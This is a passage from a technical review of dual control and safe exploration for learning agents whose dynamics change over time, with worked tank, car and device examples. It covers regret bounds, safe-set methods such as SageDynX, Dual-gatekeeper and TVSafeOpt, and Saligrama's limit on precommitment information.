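The border between the regimes is abrupt because lost profit and information grow in the same way. Charging a price d away from the one that looks best loses profit in proportion to d², and near the uninformative price, the information from each moment of sales also grows as d². If that information is worth w·d² and the lost profit is d², the net gain is (w − 1)·d², so the seller does best not to deviate at all when w is just below 1 and to deviate as far as possible when it is just above 1. Frequent switching lowers w because the seller has less time to use the information, and heavy discounting lowers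 it because the seller cares less about future profits.

### A gain that keeps changing

In the tank, ordinary operation often provides enough information that probing isn't worthwhile. Suppose the gain b changes by a random amount with variance 0.01 at each step, the agent's estimate is close to 1, and σ is 1. Ordinary corrections then keep the variance of the estimate near 0.1. Adding a random test signal of variance 0.1 to the input would lower that variance to about 0.092. This would reduce the loss by less than 0.01 per step, but the signal would increase it by more than 0.1.

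Probing is worth much more when the estimated gain is near zero, where a cautious agent risks turn-off. This risk recurs when the gain drifts back and forth through zero, which helps explain why planning to learn had a large advantage in Cervin's study of a time-varying gain.

Faster drift raises the value of a probe by leaving the agent with more uncertainty to reduce, but lowers it by making what the agent learns go out of date sooner. Amman and Tucci (2022), in *The Dual Approch in an Infinite Horizon Model with a Time-Varying Parameter*, modelled a gain that wanders but tends to return to a long-run average. If a fraction φ of the gain's distance from that average carries over at each step, then so does a fraction φ² of any reduction in the agent's variance. Half of the reduction remains after about 34 steps when φ = 0.99, but after just over three when φ = 0.9.

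Predictable change does not have this effect. Suppose the gain is either 1 or −1 and reverses with probability p at each step. An agent that has just learned the sign can expect its next cautious input to remove a share (1 − 2p)² of the squared deviation. That share is 64% when p is 0.1, zero when p is 0.5, and 64% again when p is 0.9, because the agent can then expect the sign to reverse at most steps.

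**Relearning a sign.** An agent may also not need separate probes, because its ordinary corrections reveal the information it needs. In the integrator Kjellqvist studied, the gain is known, but the controller can measure only the size of the deviation, not its sign, so a measurement doesn't show which way to push. The controller keeps a running score for each possible sign, which is higher when smaller disturbances would explain the measurements. It acts on the sign with the higher score, applying an input of 0.7 times the deviation in the opposite direction.

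If the measured size of the deviation is 10 and the controller assumes the deviation is positive, it applies −7. Without a disturbance, the next measurement is 3 if the assumption was right and 17 if it was wrong, which reveals the sign. When the deviation is only 0.1, a small disturbance can reverse its sign without the controller detecting it. Kjellqvist points out that better control makes the controller less certain of the sign, and that it loses that information entirely if the deviation reaches zero. However, a mistake about the sign does little damage near zero, and once the deviation grows, the next correction also tests the sign well.

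Kjellqvist proved that the sum of the squared states and inputs stays below 16 times the sum of the squared disturbances, plus an allowance for the starting state. A controller that minimises only the current cost can't stabilise this system. The proof assumes no sensor noise. Errors can still be large if the disturbances are large, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a tank will stay within fixed limits.

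### Experiments in economic policy

Economists have asked whether a government or central bank should deliberately vary its policy to learn how the economy works. Wieland (1999), in *Learning and Control*, computed approximately optimal decisions for a policymaker learning changing parameters, and found that these decisions involve some experimentation. Amman and Kendrick (2015), in *Comparison of Policy Functions from the Optimal Learning and Adaptive Control Frameworks*, used the policy from a related study by Beck and Wieland (2002) as a benchmark for other methods.

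In Wieland's work, as summarised by the economist Lars Svensson (2003), the optimal policy responds to a deviation more strongly than a cautious policy, and usually less strongly than a certainty-equivalent one. The motive to learn therefore offsets part of the caution. But this doesn't always happen. In a different kind of model, Martin Ellison and Natacha Valla found that the optimal policy responded less strongly than the cautious one.

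In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation in the Days of Samuelson*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) calculated how much a policymaker considering two models of the US economy would gain from deliberate experiments. In the first model, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher planned inflation lowers unemployment. In the second, which they associate with Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation does, so planned inflation brings no benefit. The two models fit the data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well but imply very different policies.

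They compared a policymaker who plans experiments with one who updates the models' probabilities after each quarter but plans as if those probabilities would never change. The expected total loss ranged from about 0.005 to 0.035, depending on unemployment and the initial belief. Deliberate experiments reduced the loss by at most about 0.000025, roughly half a percent of the smallest loss. The table shows the median number of quarters before the policymaker was almost certain of the true model, with unemployment starting at its natural rate.

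| True model | Initial probability of the Samuelson–Solow model | With deliberate experiments | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.01 | 247 | 267 |
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.28 | 52 | 65 |
| Samuelson–Solow | 0.5 | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 0.5 | 87 | 93 |
| Lucas | 0.99 | 97 | 107 |

Overall, experimenting shortened the median wait by about 10%. In the version published in 2007, Cogley and colleagues say the gains were small because random shocks were large enough to provide plenty of unintentional experiments.

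The gains from experimenting are small because the policymaker would soon learn nearly as much anyway. Knowledge going out of date can't explain the small gains, since the true model never changes in these calculations and the policymaker is very patient, so anything an experiment reveals stays useful indefinitely.

The gain from deliberate experiments depends on how much the ordinary policy varies inflation. The main calculations give inflation a tenth of the weight of unemployment. With equal weights, the ordinary policy varies inflation less and so produces less information, and the gain rises significantly. With a weight of 16 on inflation, the gain falls again because both policies keep planned inflation very close to zero.

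Cogley and colleagues caution that their policymaker faces an unusually easy problem, because it considers only two models and knows the coefficients in each exactly. A real government might not have a correct model among those it considers. They also note that many poorly designed experiments would do worse than not experimenting.

An agent therefore gains little from deliberate probing when its ordinary operation already tests the rules that matter. It gains more when it has a single distant target to hit, as in Norman's simulations, or when a part stays out of use, like the tank's reserve valve.

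### Regret when the rules keep changing

Regret bounds show how the cost of learning adds up over a long run with many changes. With changing rules, the benchmark is usually an agent that knows the current rules at every step. For bandit problems with K options, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limited the total amount of change with a variation budget V. This budget caps a sum that takes, at each step, the largest change in any option's average reward. They proved that the lowest regret any method can guarantee over T steps grows, apart from a logarithmic factor, as

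(K·V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Dividing the total regret by T gives an average regret of (K·V/T)^(1/3) per step, where V/T is the average change per step. If a run is ten times longer with the same total change, the average regret falls by slightly more than half. If the rules keep changing at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T and the average regret stays constant. Halving it would require the rules to change eight times more slowly.

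The exponents come from what Besbes and colleagues describe as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Suppose an agent facing a few options discards its data and starts again every L steps. It loses about √L in reward each time it relearns, or T/√L over a run of T steps. Between restarts, the rewards drift by about V·L/T, so the agent loses about V·L in total by acting on outdated estimates. The two losses are equal when L = (T/V)^(2/3). With V = 1 and T = 100,000, the agent should restart about every 2,150 steps.

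Luo, Gupta and Kolar (2021), in *Dynamic Regret Minimization for Control of Non-stationary Linear Dynamical Systems*, found a lower rate for linear systems with quadratic costs. With V now measuring the total change in the dynamics, the best achievable regret grows as

V^(2/5) · T^(3/5)

apart from logarithmic factors. The rate is lower because the cost of a small model error grows with its square, so slightly outdated data do less harm. The total cost of outdated estimates is about V²·L²/T, and the best interval between restarts rises to (T/V)^(4/5), or 10,000 steps in the same example. If the dynamics instead stay constant within each of S periods, the regret grows as √(S·T), because each period of T/S steps costs about √(T/S).

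A fixed schedule of restarts works when the changes are all of similar size. Wei and Srivastava (2021) showed in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that periodic resets, a sliding window and gradual discounting of old data can all achieve the best possible rate in the bandit problem. Luo and colleagues proved that this isn't true of linear control. When frequent small changes mix with rare large ones, no fixed interval suits both, and a broad class of methods with fixed restarts has regret of at least order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), even with the best interval.

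Their own algorithm adapts to the changes. It treats its latest estimate as true and adds random noise to the input. At random times it increases the noise, using short periods of strong noise to look for large changes and longer periods of weaker noise to look for small ones. If a new estimate differs too much from the previous one, the algorithm discards its data and starts again. It doesn't need V as an input.

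Large changes are easier to notice. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) studied pricing under changing demand and found that gradual change is harder to handle than occasional bursts, because it can go undetected while revenue falls. They recommend discounting old data when demand drifts and testing for a change when it jumps.

Even with perfect measurements, an agent loses some reward keeping up with change, because an option can improve while the agent isn't using it. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) separated this loss from the loss due to averaging out noise. Suppose an option is worse than the usual one by 0.5 but may become better by 0.5 at some unknown time. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that checks the option twenty times at random loses 10 in total reward if nothing changes. If the option improves early in the run, the agent takes about 500 steps to notice and loses about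 250. Halving the number of checks halves the loss from monitoring but doubles the loss after a change. Zhang proved that, for problems of this kind, no method can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

An agent that knows how much the rules can change needs to do less monitoring. If rewards are noise-free and no option's reward can move by more than B over the whole run, the agent can permanently drop any option that starts more than 2B below the best. An agent that doesn't know B has no such guarantee. Zhang showed that any single policy used for all values of B must sometimes have higher regret than a policy designed for the true value, by a factor that grows as (T/K)^(1/4).

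The break-even calculation assumed that a change makes earlier knowledge worthless, but a system may return to rules it has followed before. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan and Etesami, 2026) studies a linear system that moves between a fixed number of modes with unknown dynamics. At each switch, the agent is told which mode comes next, and it decides when to switch. The main part of its expected regret grows as the number of switches to the power 3/4, so the average regret per switch falls as the agent gathers more data on each mode. A further term counts the switches that tend to worsen performance at later ones. These results depend on the agent being told the mode, which an agent with a reversed valve doesn't know.

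*Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) measures regret against two standard families of controllers and allows arbitrary bounded disturbances. It shows that if the agent doesn't know the dynamics, no algorithm can make the average regret per step shrink towards zero unless the variability of the system's response to inputs also does. This variability is no obstacle when the agent knows the changing dynamics.

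*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) extends the variation budget to nonlinear systems and measures change from one episode to the next. An agent controlling a single tank has no separate episodes and must survive every change as it happens.

Luo and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by assuming that the agent always has a backup controller that stabilises the current system. Their algorithm switches to the backup when the state becomes too large and resumes learning once it is small again. For a tank whose valve can reverse, each sign needs a different backup, so supplying the right one would reveal the sign of the gain, the main thing the agent needs to learn. The backup also takes over only after the state has crossed a threshold, by which time the tank may have overflowed, and the regret bound counts that excursion as ordinary regret.

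## Probing inside a safe set after the model has gone out of date

An agent with a safety limit needs to check each input before applying it. Caution doesn't provide this check, because it lowers a loss averaged over the plausible models, while the limit has to hold under every one of them.

### When a cautious input is unsafe

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 60 m ahead. Under full braking it decelerates at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, and the controller considers the two equally likely. The controller aims for a comfortable 4 m/s², with a penalty equal to the squared difference from that target. The cautious formula gives 60% braking, with an expected penalty of 1.6. On a wet road, the car then decelerates at only 2.4 m/s² and needs 83 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle. Full braking has an expected penalty of 8, but it stops the car within 50 m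 on either road. It also gives nearly three times as much information about the road.

The controller can still brake gently at first, if it doesn't do so for too long. On the wet road, it can brake at 60% for 1.3 seconds and still stop in time by then braking fully, but after 1.4 seconds at 60%, full braking is too late.

The safe set contains the states from which the agent can keep within its limits under every plausible model. Here, a state is in the safe set if the distance to the obstacle is at least the wet-road stopping distance, v²/8 at speed v. Full braking is the backup plan, a plan that keeps the system safe from the present state onwards. A controller has recursive feasibility if having a safe plan at one step guarantees that it will have one at the next. It can ensure this by applying an input only if the backup plan will still work from every state the input might lead to.

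When the agent can't rule models out with certainty, any safety guarantee has to be probabilistic. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) defines safety as staying within the limits at all future times with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ.

Some methods give weaker safety guarantees. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses soft constraints, which limit the expected total of a safety cost and so permit some violations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that limits the share of steps with a violation. The method becomes more conservative after each violation and less so after each safe step. With a permitted rate of 5%, nineteen safe steps cancel out one violation. Such a limit may suit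 a process that produces an occasional faulty item, but not a tank that must never overflow.

### Exploring without leaving the safe set

Safe exploration repeats the same check as the plausible set shrinks. Suppose that in one round in the tank, the noise never exceeds 1 in size, the level must stay between −10 and 10, and the gain b could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. Every level within the limits is then safe, because the agent knows which way the valve works and can always push the level back. From a level of 4, the strongest downward input it can safely apply is −6.5, which would bring the level to exactly −10 with a gain of 2 and the worst noise.

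If the true gain is 1 and the noise happens to be zero, the level falls to −2.5. Only gains between about 0.85 and 1.15 are consistent with this result. With the old plausible set, the largest safe upward input from −2.5 would have been 5.75, but with the new one it is 9.97. A stronger input can narrow the set further, and the agent keeps probing until no safe input would provide useful information.

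In a more complex system, the agent has to travel to informative states, but it can't steer reliably because it doesn't know the dynamics. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, address this problem for an agent that learns in one continuous run. The agent models the dynamics with a Gaussian process and keeps a confidence set of the models that fit its data. In each round:

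1. It searches for a policy that would keep the system within its limits under every model in the set and end in a known safe set.
2. The policy must also, according to at least one of the models, pass through a state and action where the remaining uncertainty exceeds a threshold.
3. The agent carries out the policy and records the results.
4. It updates the confidence set and plans again from its new state.

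The agent gains information even if it misses the uncertain state it was aiming for. If the system follows the predicted path, the agent reaches that state and measures it. If the system strays further from the path than noise and small model errors could explain, the model was inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent now has data from there.

Because prediction errors build up along the path, the planning threshold ε_d must be higher than ε_c, the uncertainty that counts as informative:

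ε_d = ε_c + L_w·S·(ε_c + η)

η is the largest possible noise, L_w limits how sharply the uncertainty can vary between nearby states, and S grows with the length of the plan. For a ten-step plan with L_w = 0.1, S is 10 if nearby paths move closer by 10% per step, and the threshold is 2ε_c + η. If they can spread apart by 40% per step, S is 113 and the threshold rises to about 12ε_c + 11η. Noise therefore limits how precisely the agent can learn, especially in unstable systems.

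Exploration ends when the agent can find no policy that meets both conditions. Prajapat and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never breaks a limit and exploration ends after a bounded number of rounds. By then, the agent can certify essentially every policy that is truly safe by a chosen margin, as long as a continuous series of safe policies leads to it. It therefore can't discover safe behaviour that it could reach only by trying unsafe behaviour.

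Learning this much may take far longer than the task justifies. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares two rewards before each round: an optimistic one, the highest that any plausible model allows, and a pessimistic one, the most the agent can guarantee with a policy that is safe under every plausible model. The agent stops exploring once the gap is within a set tolerance. If the optimistic reward is 100 and the pessimistic one is 97, further learning could gain the agent at most 3. The proof shows that SageDynX stays safe, stops within the same number of rounds and ends with a policy close to the best one, judged over a finite planning horizon. Throughout, the agent keeps a path back to the safe set, but it usually replans without taking it.

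Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in two simulations, repeating each with ten random seeds. In one, a drone with six state variables followed a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances. In the other, a car with four state variables followed a racetrack. One baseline used only prior data, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task. SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative regret of either baseline. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which was possible because the software checked a finite sample of models instead of the entire confidence set.

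The guarantee requires a starting region in which one fixed control rule keeps the system safe under every plausible model. A tank whose valve may be reversed has no such region, because no fixed rule works for both valve directions.

An agent can also wait to explore until it is too uncertain to identify a safe input. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025), a safety filter changes the planned input as little as possible to make it safe under every plausible model. When no input qualifies, the agent starts to explore. The filter's safety margin ensures that the system is still some distance from the boundary of the safe set, which leaves time to collect the data the filter needs to find a safe input again.

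### Allowing a probe only when a backup exists

Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, separate the search for a good probe from the decision to allow it. Their controller first computes a backup path to the goal, then surrounds the path with a tube containing every state the system could reach, given the plausible parameters and the largest disturbance.

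The controller then generates exploratory detours of different lengths that all rejoin the backup path. This search ignores safety, so the controller builds a tube around each detour and rejects any detour that could break a limit. It also rejects any that would take the mission's predicted cost over a budget. From the rest, it chooses the detour with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, discounted for length. If none remain, it follows the backup path.

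To predict the reduction, the controller computes which parameter values the planned measurements might not distinguish. In the tank, with noise of at most 1, an input of 6.5 may not distinguish two gains that differ by up to 2/6.5, or 0.31. A plausible gain could therefore be up to 0.31 above or below the true gain, which gives a predicted width of at most 0.62 for the plausible set. The actual probe narrowed the width to 0.31. In a moving system, the prediction also assumes that the system follows the planned path exactly.

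Naveed and colleagues simulated a drone with unknown air resistance. Its cost budget was 110% of the cost of a baseline robust controller that never updated its model. With one unknown drag coefficient, the new method narrowed the range of plausible values by 88%, at 82.5% of the baseline cost. With two, it narrowed the ranges by 34.0% and 88.8%, at 81.3% of the baseline cost. In the second test, a narrow corridor ruled out many detours, which limited what the drone could learn about the first coefficient. Neither test included a passive learner, so the results don't show how much of the cost reduction came from exploration.

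The successor, Dual-gatekeeper, makes that comparison. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also strengthens the safety check. The real system may be unable to rejoin the backup path even if the planned detour meets it, so the drone's entire exploratory tube must now fit inside the backup tube where the two paths meet. The budget now limits the predicted extra cost of exploration instead of the total mission cost.

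Tests of the method covered three drone courses and a simulated car race with unknown tyre friction. The weighted-information baseline uses an information bonus. The table gives mission costs as percentages of the cost without learning.

| Test | Passive learning | Weighted information | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, course 1 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| Drone, course 2 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 |
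| Drone, course 3 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| Racing car | 14.9 | 15.3 | 14.5 |

Passive learning produced most of the improvement, cutting the car's lap time from 244.9 to 77.1 seconds. Safe exploration saved another 0.7 seconds. The weighted method learned slightly more than Dual-gatekeeper in every test in the table but had a higher cost, because it kept exploring after the information had stopped being useful. In the race, it spent 71 seconds driving to gather information, compared with 10.5 for Dual-gatekeeper.

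The drone's tubes cover every plausible parameter, but the racing version has a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. It simulates each candidate plan 1,000 times with randomly drawn friction and disturbances, and accepts the plan if a statistical upper bound on the failure rate is below a set tolerance. The researchers tried three tolerances on a road with the lowest friction in the controller's plausible range.

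At a tolerance of 1%, the chosen plan failed in none of its 1,000 simulations, and the real run broke no limits. At 5% and 10%, the chosen plans failed in 22 and 66 simulations respectively, and the tyres exceeded their force limit in both real runs. A plan that fails in 2.2% of simulations across many friction values may fail much more often at the lowest value, and the real road has only one value. This test has the same weakness as a cautious controller, because it averages over models when safety depends on the true one. Its certificate also covers only one planning decision, not a whole lap.

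### How a change invalidates a safety certificate

All these proofs assume that the dynamics are fixed. Naveed and colleagues state that the unknown parameters are constant, and Prajapat and colleagues assume that the safe set never shrinks. As with targeted exploration, the guarantee fails if a change puts the true model outside the plausible set.

In the tank, the agent has narrowed the gain to between 0.85 and 1.15, and the level is −2.5. If the gain then jumps from 1 to 1.8, the largest input the agent considers safe, 9.97, will raise the level to about 15 and overflow the tank. Before its first probe, the agent knew the gain less precisely and would have applied at most 5.75. That input is safe even with the new gain, so learning the old gain accurately removed the margin that would have prevented the overflow.

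Smaller inputs may not reveal the change. An input of 1 would move the level only 0.8 further than the agent expects, a difference that noise could explain.

The backup plan can fail at the same time as the probe, because the agent checked both against the same plausible set. When Dual-gatekeeper can't verify any new policy, it continues with the last one it accepted, whose certificate is based on the older model.

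Correcting the model can also leave the agent with no certified plan. The usual proof of recursive feasibility takes the previous plan, drops the move the agent has just made and adds a safe final move. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses this argument, which requires every new plausible set to lie inside the previous one. Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and its model gives a minimum deceleration of 4 m/s² under full braking. It can just stop in time. If new data lower that figure to 3 m/s², the car may need 67 m to stop, and no plan passes the check. If the controller kept the old figure, it would still have a certified plan, but the car might not stop in time.

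Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) point out in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* that no method can guarantee safety in advance against arbitrary changes. The designer has to assume something about how the system can change. Suppose the tank's gain always lies between 0.5 and 2 and normally drifts by at most 0.05 per step. The table shows what different plausible sets would allow at a level of −2.5, and how high the level could go if the gain were really 1.8.

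| Plausible set | Gains considered | Largest upward input allowed | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.85 to 1.15 | 9.97 | 16.4 |
| Widened for one step of drift | 0.80 to 1.20 | 9.55 | 15.7 |
| Widened for 13 steps of drift | 0.50 to 1.80 | 6.37 | 10.0 |
| Reset to the full range | 0.50 to 2.00 | 5.75 | 8.9 |

Widening the set gradually has little downside at first and protects against slow drift, but it doesn't protect against a sudden change. A full reset protects against both but discards everything the agent has learned.

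### Widening the set by a bound on drift

A drift bound can restore recursive feasibility if the agent applies it to its plans in advance. The agent checks the next move against a slightly widened set of possible parameters, the move after that against a wider one, and so on. When new data arrive, the set for any given future step can only shrink, so the old plan remains valid. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) proves recursive feasibility this way and requires the end of every plan to be safe for the full original range of parameters.

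*Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) relies on the same two conditions: a known bound on drift and a final state that is safe for the full range. It notes that these conditions make the controller more conservative. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) extends its own method to slowly varying parameters, with a similar bound on the change per step.

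Designers also use drift bounds when tuning a controller by trial and error. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the agent tries settings, predicts the results of untried ones with a Gaussian process, and expands from settings known to be safe. The standard algorithm, SafeOpt, assumes that a safe setting stays safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) introduces TVSafeOpt, which widens every confidence interval at each step by the most the system could have changed. It also adds a safety margin for the next step's change, so its safe set can shrink.

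In a two-dimensional simulation, SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt started from the same setting, which later became unsafe. TVSafeOpt stopped classifying it as safe, but SafeOpt did not. TVSafeOpt also had 77% lower regret.

In a second simulation, of three gas compressors with changing demand, TVSafeOpt's safe set contained 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but it covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and regret was 75% higher. Li and colleagues note that the bounds on change that TVSafeOpt requires are hard to estimate in practice. If the safe set becomes empty, TVSafeOpt stops, but the compressors still need some setting, so the operator needs a separate fallback.

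A softer alternative is to treat old observations as less certain. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) does this for a system whose damping drifts. The extra uncertainty slowed learning, and the algorithm met its stopping criterion in only 74 of 300 iterations on average. In hardware tests with sudden changes, the method broke no constraints, but Holzapfel and colleagues point out that it needs measurements describing the change. An agent with a hidden fault doesn't have these measurements.

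### Discarding old data

When changes are abrupt and rare, the agent can keep a narrow plausible set between changes and start again when it detects one. Holzapfel and colleagues developed Event-Triggered SafeOpt for this case. After each trial, the algorithm compares measured performance with its prediction. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it discards its data, returns to a backup controller and restarts safe exploration from there.

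They tuned a small quadcopter's controller in simulation and on real hardware. Ordinary SafeOpt could fail after the dynamics changed, both during its search and after it had settled on a controller. The event-triggered version remained safe in these tests.

The algorithm's safety proof requires that the backup controller be safe before and after every change, that the system stay the same for a minimum time between changes, and that the trigger detect every change that matters. The settings in use when a change happens must also avoid immediate failure, because the agent can't react until it has flown with them. The trigger is least sensitive during exploration, when the algorithm deliberately tries settings with uncertain results and so allows larger deviations from its predictions.

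Deleting data on a schedule requires no trigger, but the designer must still allow for drift since the last deletion. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* compares full resets with a sliding window of recent data. In both cases, drift adds a bias that the ordinary confidence interval does not include. Suppose the tank's gain rises steadily by 0.01 per step and the agent averages its last 100 observations, using inputs about as large as the noise. The standard error is 0.1, so an interval of two standard errors extends 0.2 either way. But the estimate lags the true gain by about 0.5, so the true gain is well outside the interval. With 20 observations, the lag falls to 0.1 and the interval widens to about 0.45 either way, so it usually contains the true gain.

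An agent that discards old data must also relearn earlier conditions when they return. Coursey and colleagues tested whether learning agents could stay safe through a series of changes without forgetting earlier ones. In two of their three benchmarks, simulated robots with a speed limit lost and regained limbs every million steps. In the third, a robot arm had to do different tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally failed to stay safe without forgetting, even though the agents knew when each change happened and the constraints were soft. Penalising changes to the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks helped only partly.

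### Retreating to a smaller safe set

The agent can put off updating the model and move to states that would remain safe under a much wider range of models. For the car, this means keeping a greater distance or driving more slowly. With 50 m of clear road, it can travel at 20 m/s if full braking slows it by at least 4 m/s². If the controller must allow for 2 m/s², it can travel at only 14 m/s. The car stays slower for as long as the controller keeps to the smaller set, even if the brakes are fine.

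Retreating to a smaller safe set is most reliable before the dynamics change. Once the car's brakes have weakened, it has to slow down with those brakes, and the path to the smaller set may no longer be safe. An agent that waits for an alarm therefore needs enough room for both the delay before the alarm and the retreat.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state as unsafe if the agent couldn't adapt quickly enough to a forecast change. For example, if a car moving at 20 m/s needs two seconds to learn how its brakes work on ice, it travels 40 m in that time, so it needs at least that much extra distance before it reaches the ice. In a simulated driving test, the method reduced safety violations mainly in the short periods around changes.

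A related method, LILAC+, also adjusts the safety constraints to current and forecast conditions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested it on a simulated motorway merge, including conditions absent from training. LILAC+ had fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or none, and its reward remained competitive. The result depends on how well the agent estimates the conditions and on whether a safe response is still possible when it acts. A forecast gives the agent time to slow down before the road changes, but it can't help with a fault that the data gives no sign of.

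## When no safe experiment can tell the agent enough

Safe exploration makes progress only while some safe input remains informative. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, studies systems in which safe inputs provide information, but only up to a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. If that limit is too low, the agent has to give up much of the reward it could have earned, even with a better estimator.

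### Committing to a model

Saligrama requires uniform safety. The agent follows a single policy, which may respond to data in any way. Under every model in the initial plausible set, the probability that this policy ever breaks a limit must be at most a small number η.

The benchmark is an oracle, a controller that is given the true model and has to be safe only under that model. Regret is the oracle's expected reward minus the agent's. Unlike the earlier benchmark for the tank, this oracle has a safety limit, so its advantage comes only from having the true model.

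Commitment is the first action that leaves no safe continuation under some model that was still plausible. In the earlier example of the car on a road that may be wet, a controller that brakes gently for too long commits to the assumption that the road is dry. It does so when full braking could no longer stop the car in time on a wet road, which happens while the car is still more than 30 m from the obstacle.

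An agent may commit once its data have made the dangerous model sufficiently unlikely. But it has to choose the committing action before it sees the result, and if the result suggests that the dangerous model is correct, the agent has no safe way to continue. Therefore, only observations made before the action can justify it. Saligrama calls the information in these observations *precommitment information*.

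The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models measures this information. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the true model than under the alternative, averaged over the data that the true model would produce. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Evidence of 1 nat multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by about 2.7, and 13.8 nats multiply them by about a million. If two models' predictions for a measurement differ by Δ and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the measurement provides Δ²/(2σ²) nats on average. Precommitment information is the most information that any uniformly safe policy can collect before it commits.

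### A device with limited headroom

Saligrama's main example is a device that may be healthy or worn. At each step the agent chooses an input u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The device's thermal headroom, the further heating it can tolerate, falls by θ·u² each step and must never go below zero. A healthy device has θ = 0 and never heats up. Suppose a worn one has θ = 1, the headroom starts at 1, and the run lasts T = 1,000 steps. The agent can't see the headroom, only θ·u plus noise of variance 1. The allowed risk is 1/T², or one in a million.

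On a healthy device the oracle applies an input of 1 at every step and earns 1,000. An agent that must also protect a worn device has to keep the sum of u² at or below 1. The most it can earn within this limit is 31.6, by applying about 0.032 at every step.

Each input provides u²/2 nats about whether the device is worn, so the agent can collect at most 0.5 nats before it commits, whether it uses its headroom on one full-strength input or a thousand weak ones. To commit on most healthy devices but on no more than one worn device in a million, it needs about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A longer run increases the shortfall, because the allowed risk falls while the available evidence stays the same.

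| Steps | Evidence needed (nats) | Evidence available (nats) | Always-safe reward | Oracle's reward, healthy device | Regret at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 294 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 3,002 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 303,000 |

The last column uses the simplest form of Saligrama's bound, which is quite loose. Under the exact form, the agent in the 1,000-step run can commit on at most about 5% of healthy devices, which raises the minimum regret to about 919. Even the exact bound is loose. All the evidence together is worth one measurement on which healthy and worn devices differ by one standard deviation. With that much evidence, the best possible test that wrongly clears one worn device in a million correctly clears only about one healthy device in 11,000. In practice, the agent therefore loses almost all of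 the 968 difference between the oracle's reward and the always-safe reward.

An agent that ignored the danger and ran at full strength would collect half a nat per step, or 500 nats in all, and would identify the device beyond doubt. But a worn device would overheat at the second step. Counting all 500 nats in the complete record of a run would therefore wrongly suggest that the agent can easily learn which device it has.

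### The premises of the theorem

The general theorem compares a target model, under which committing would pay, with an alternative under which it would be unsafe. In the example these are the healthy and the worn device. The argument has four parts:

1. Safety makes commitment rare under the alternative. The agent commits there with probability at most α. If commitment always leads to a violation, α is at most η.
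2. Before it commits, the agent can collect at most I nats.
3. Failing to commit is costly under the target. If the agent fails to commit with probability q, its regret is at least G·q − ζ. G is the reward available only through commitment, and ζ is a small allowance for runs that break a limit.
4. A decision can't distinguish two models better than the data behind it. If the data look nearly the same under both models, the agent must commit about equally often under both.

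It follows that under the target the agent fails to commit with probability at least ½·e^(−I) − α, and so

regret ≥ G·(½·e^(−I) − α) − ζ

For the device, G is 968.4, I is 0.5, α is one in a million and ζ is 0.001, which gives 293.7.

The first three parts are premises that someone has to check for each system, and the fourth is a general fact of information theory. The theorem doesn't require linear dynamics or Gaussian noise, and it covers randomised policies.

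When I stays bounded and the allowed risk shrinks, the agent loses at least a fixed fraction of G. Whether regret grows in proportion to T depends on G. In the example, it does because a healthy device never heats up. If the better device had θ = 0.25 instead of 0, its oracle would earn only 63.2 and the simple bound would fall to 11.9. Both the oracle's advantage and the bound would grow as √T. The average regret per step could shrink towards zero, but the agent would still lose at least a fixed fraction of the oracle's advantage.

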